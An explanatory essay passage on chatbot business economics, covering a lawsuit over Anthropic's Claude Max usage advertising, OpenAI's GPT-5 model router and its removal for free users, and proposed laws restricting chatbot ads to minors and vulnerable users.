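Subscribers who use a chatbot heavily can cost a company more than they pay. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits on Claude in August 2025, it said that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. A company in this position wants its heaviest users to use less, but it has to achieve this without losing them or misleading them about what they bought.

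A lawsuit accuses Anthropic of misleading them. The company advertised its $100 and $200 Max plans as giving five and 20 times more usage than the $20 Pro plan. Those multiples applied to each five-hour session, but a separate weekly limit did not rise by as much. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly must face claims its Claude Max ads misled users*, reports the customers' calculations for one Claude model:

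| Plan | Advertised usage | Weekly usage, according to the customers | Cost per unit of weekly usage, compared with Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, $20 | 1 | 1 | The same |
| Max, $100 | 5 times | 3.5 times | 43% more |
| Max, $200 | 20 times | 6 times | 67% more |

The last column follows from the prices. If the advertised multiple had applied to the whole week, the $200 plan would have cost half as much per unit as Pro.

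Suppose Pro allowed 10 tasks in a session and 100 in a week, so a subscriber could use ten full sessions a week. On the $200 plan, each session would allow 200 tasks, but the weekly limit would be 600, so three full sessions would use it up. Someone who worked intensively one day a week would get most of the benefit, while someone who worked steadily every day would get much less than advertised.

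Anthropic argued that customers should have understood the multiples as applying to each session, and pointed to a help page. In November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse noted that the page was two links away from the main sales pages. He found that people who pay monthly could reasonably expect the extra usage to apply to the month, and let claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract go ahead. He dismissed the claims based on California's laws against false advertising and unfair business practices, and the argument that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during a period customers had already paid for. The ruling decides only which claims can continue, so Anthropic may still win.

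The alleged deception was in the sales pitch, not in Claude's replies, so an audit of the chatbot's honesty would have found nothing wrong.

A company can also save money by sending some messages to a cheaper model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, a program that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower one that reasoned before answering. At first, the router gave some users more computing power. Altman said that the share of free users who used reasoning on a given day rose from less than 1 percent to 7 percent. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had removed the router for Free and Go users, whose messages would go to the fast model by default. A person familiar with the matter told the magazine that the router had reduced the number of daily users.

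If that source was right, the cheaper model was also better for engagement, because people dislike waiting. The company would then have had two reasons to give quick answers, lower costs and more users, even when a question about a contract or a rash needed more thought. Users who can't judge the advice may not realise what they lost and may even prefer the faster reply.

Routing can also send conversations to more expensive models. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some emotionally sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which it considered safer. Some users complained because they had chosen GPT-4o and missed its warmth. Because routing can cut costs in some conversations and raise them to protect users in others, a router should be judged by how it handles particular kinds of message.

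### Proposed limits on chatbot ads

Lawmakers have begun to propose limits on advertising in chatbots. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies in January 2026 to ask about their plans for ads, and has proposed a bill to protect minors from chatbot advertising.

OpenAI already excludes users it believes to be under 18 from ads. A law against showing ads to minors would extend that protection to companies that have promised nothing, and would prevent OpenAI from dropping it to raise revenue. Enforcement would depend on recognising minors. If an age filter caught 95 percent of them, a chatbot with 10 million users under 18 would still show ads to 500,000. A company could reduce that number by treating anyone of uncertain age as a minor, but it would lose ad revenue from the adults in that group. It therefore has a financial reason to set the filter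 loosely unless the law fixes a standard.

People can also be vulnerable for reasons other than age. The customer in the payday-loan tests who couldn't afford a brother's insulin may well have been an adult. A rule against ads in conversations about health or debt would protect such people better, but OpenAI would have to classify private conversations accurately to follow it. A cap on the number of ads for everyone would be simpler, but in the model by Ji, Xu and Feng, too strict a cap led the company to cut the quality of its cheapest service.

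A ban that covered only ads shown inside a chatbot would let Meta continue to learn a teenager's interests from conversations and use them to target ads on Instagram. To prevent that, the law would also have to restrict the use of conversations for targeting, wherever the ads appear.
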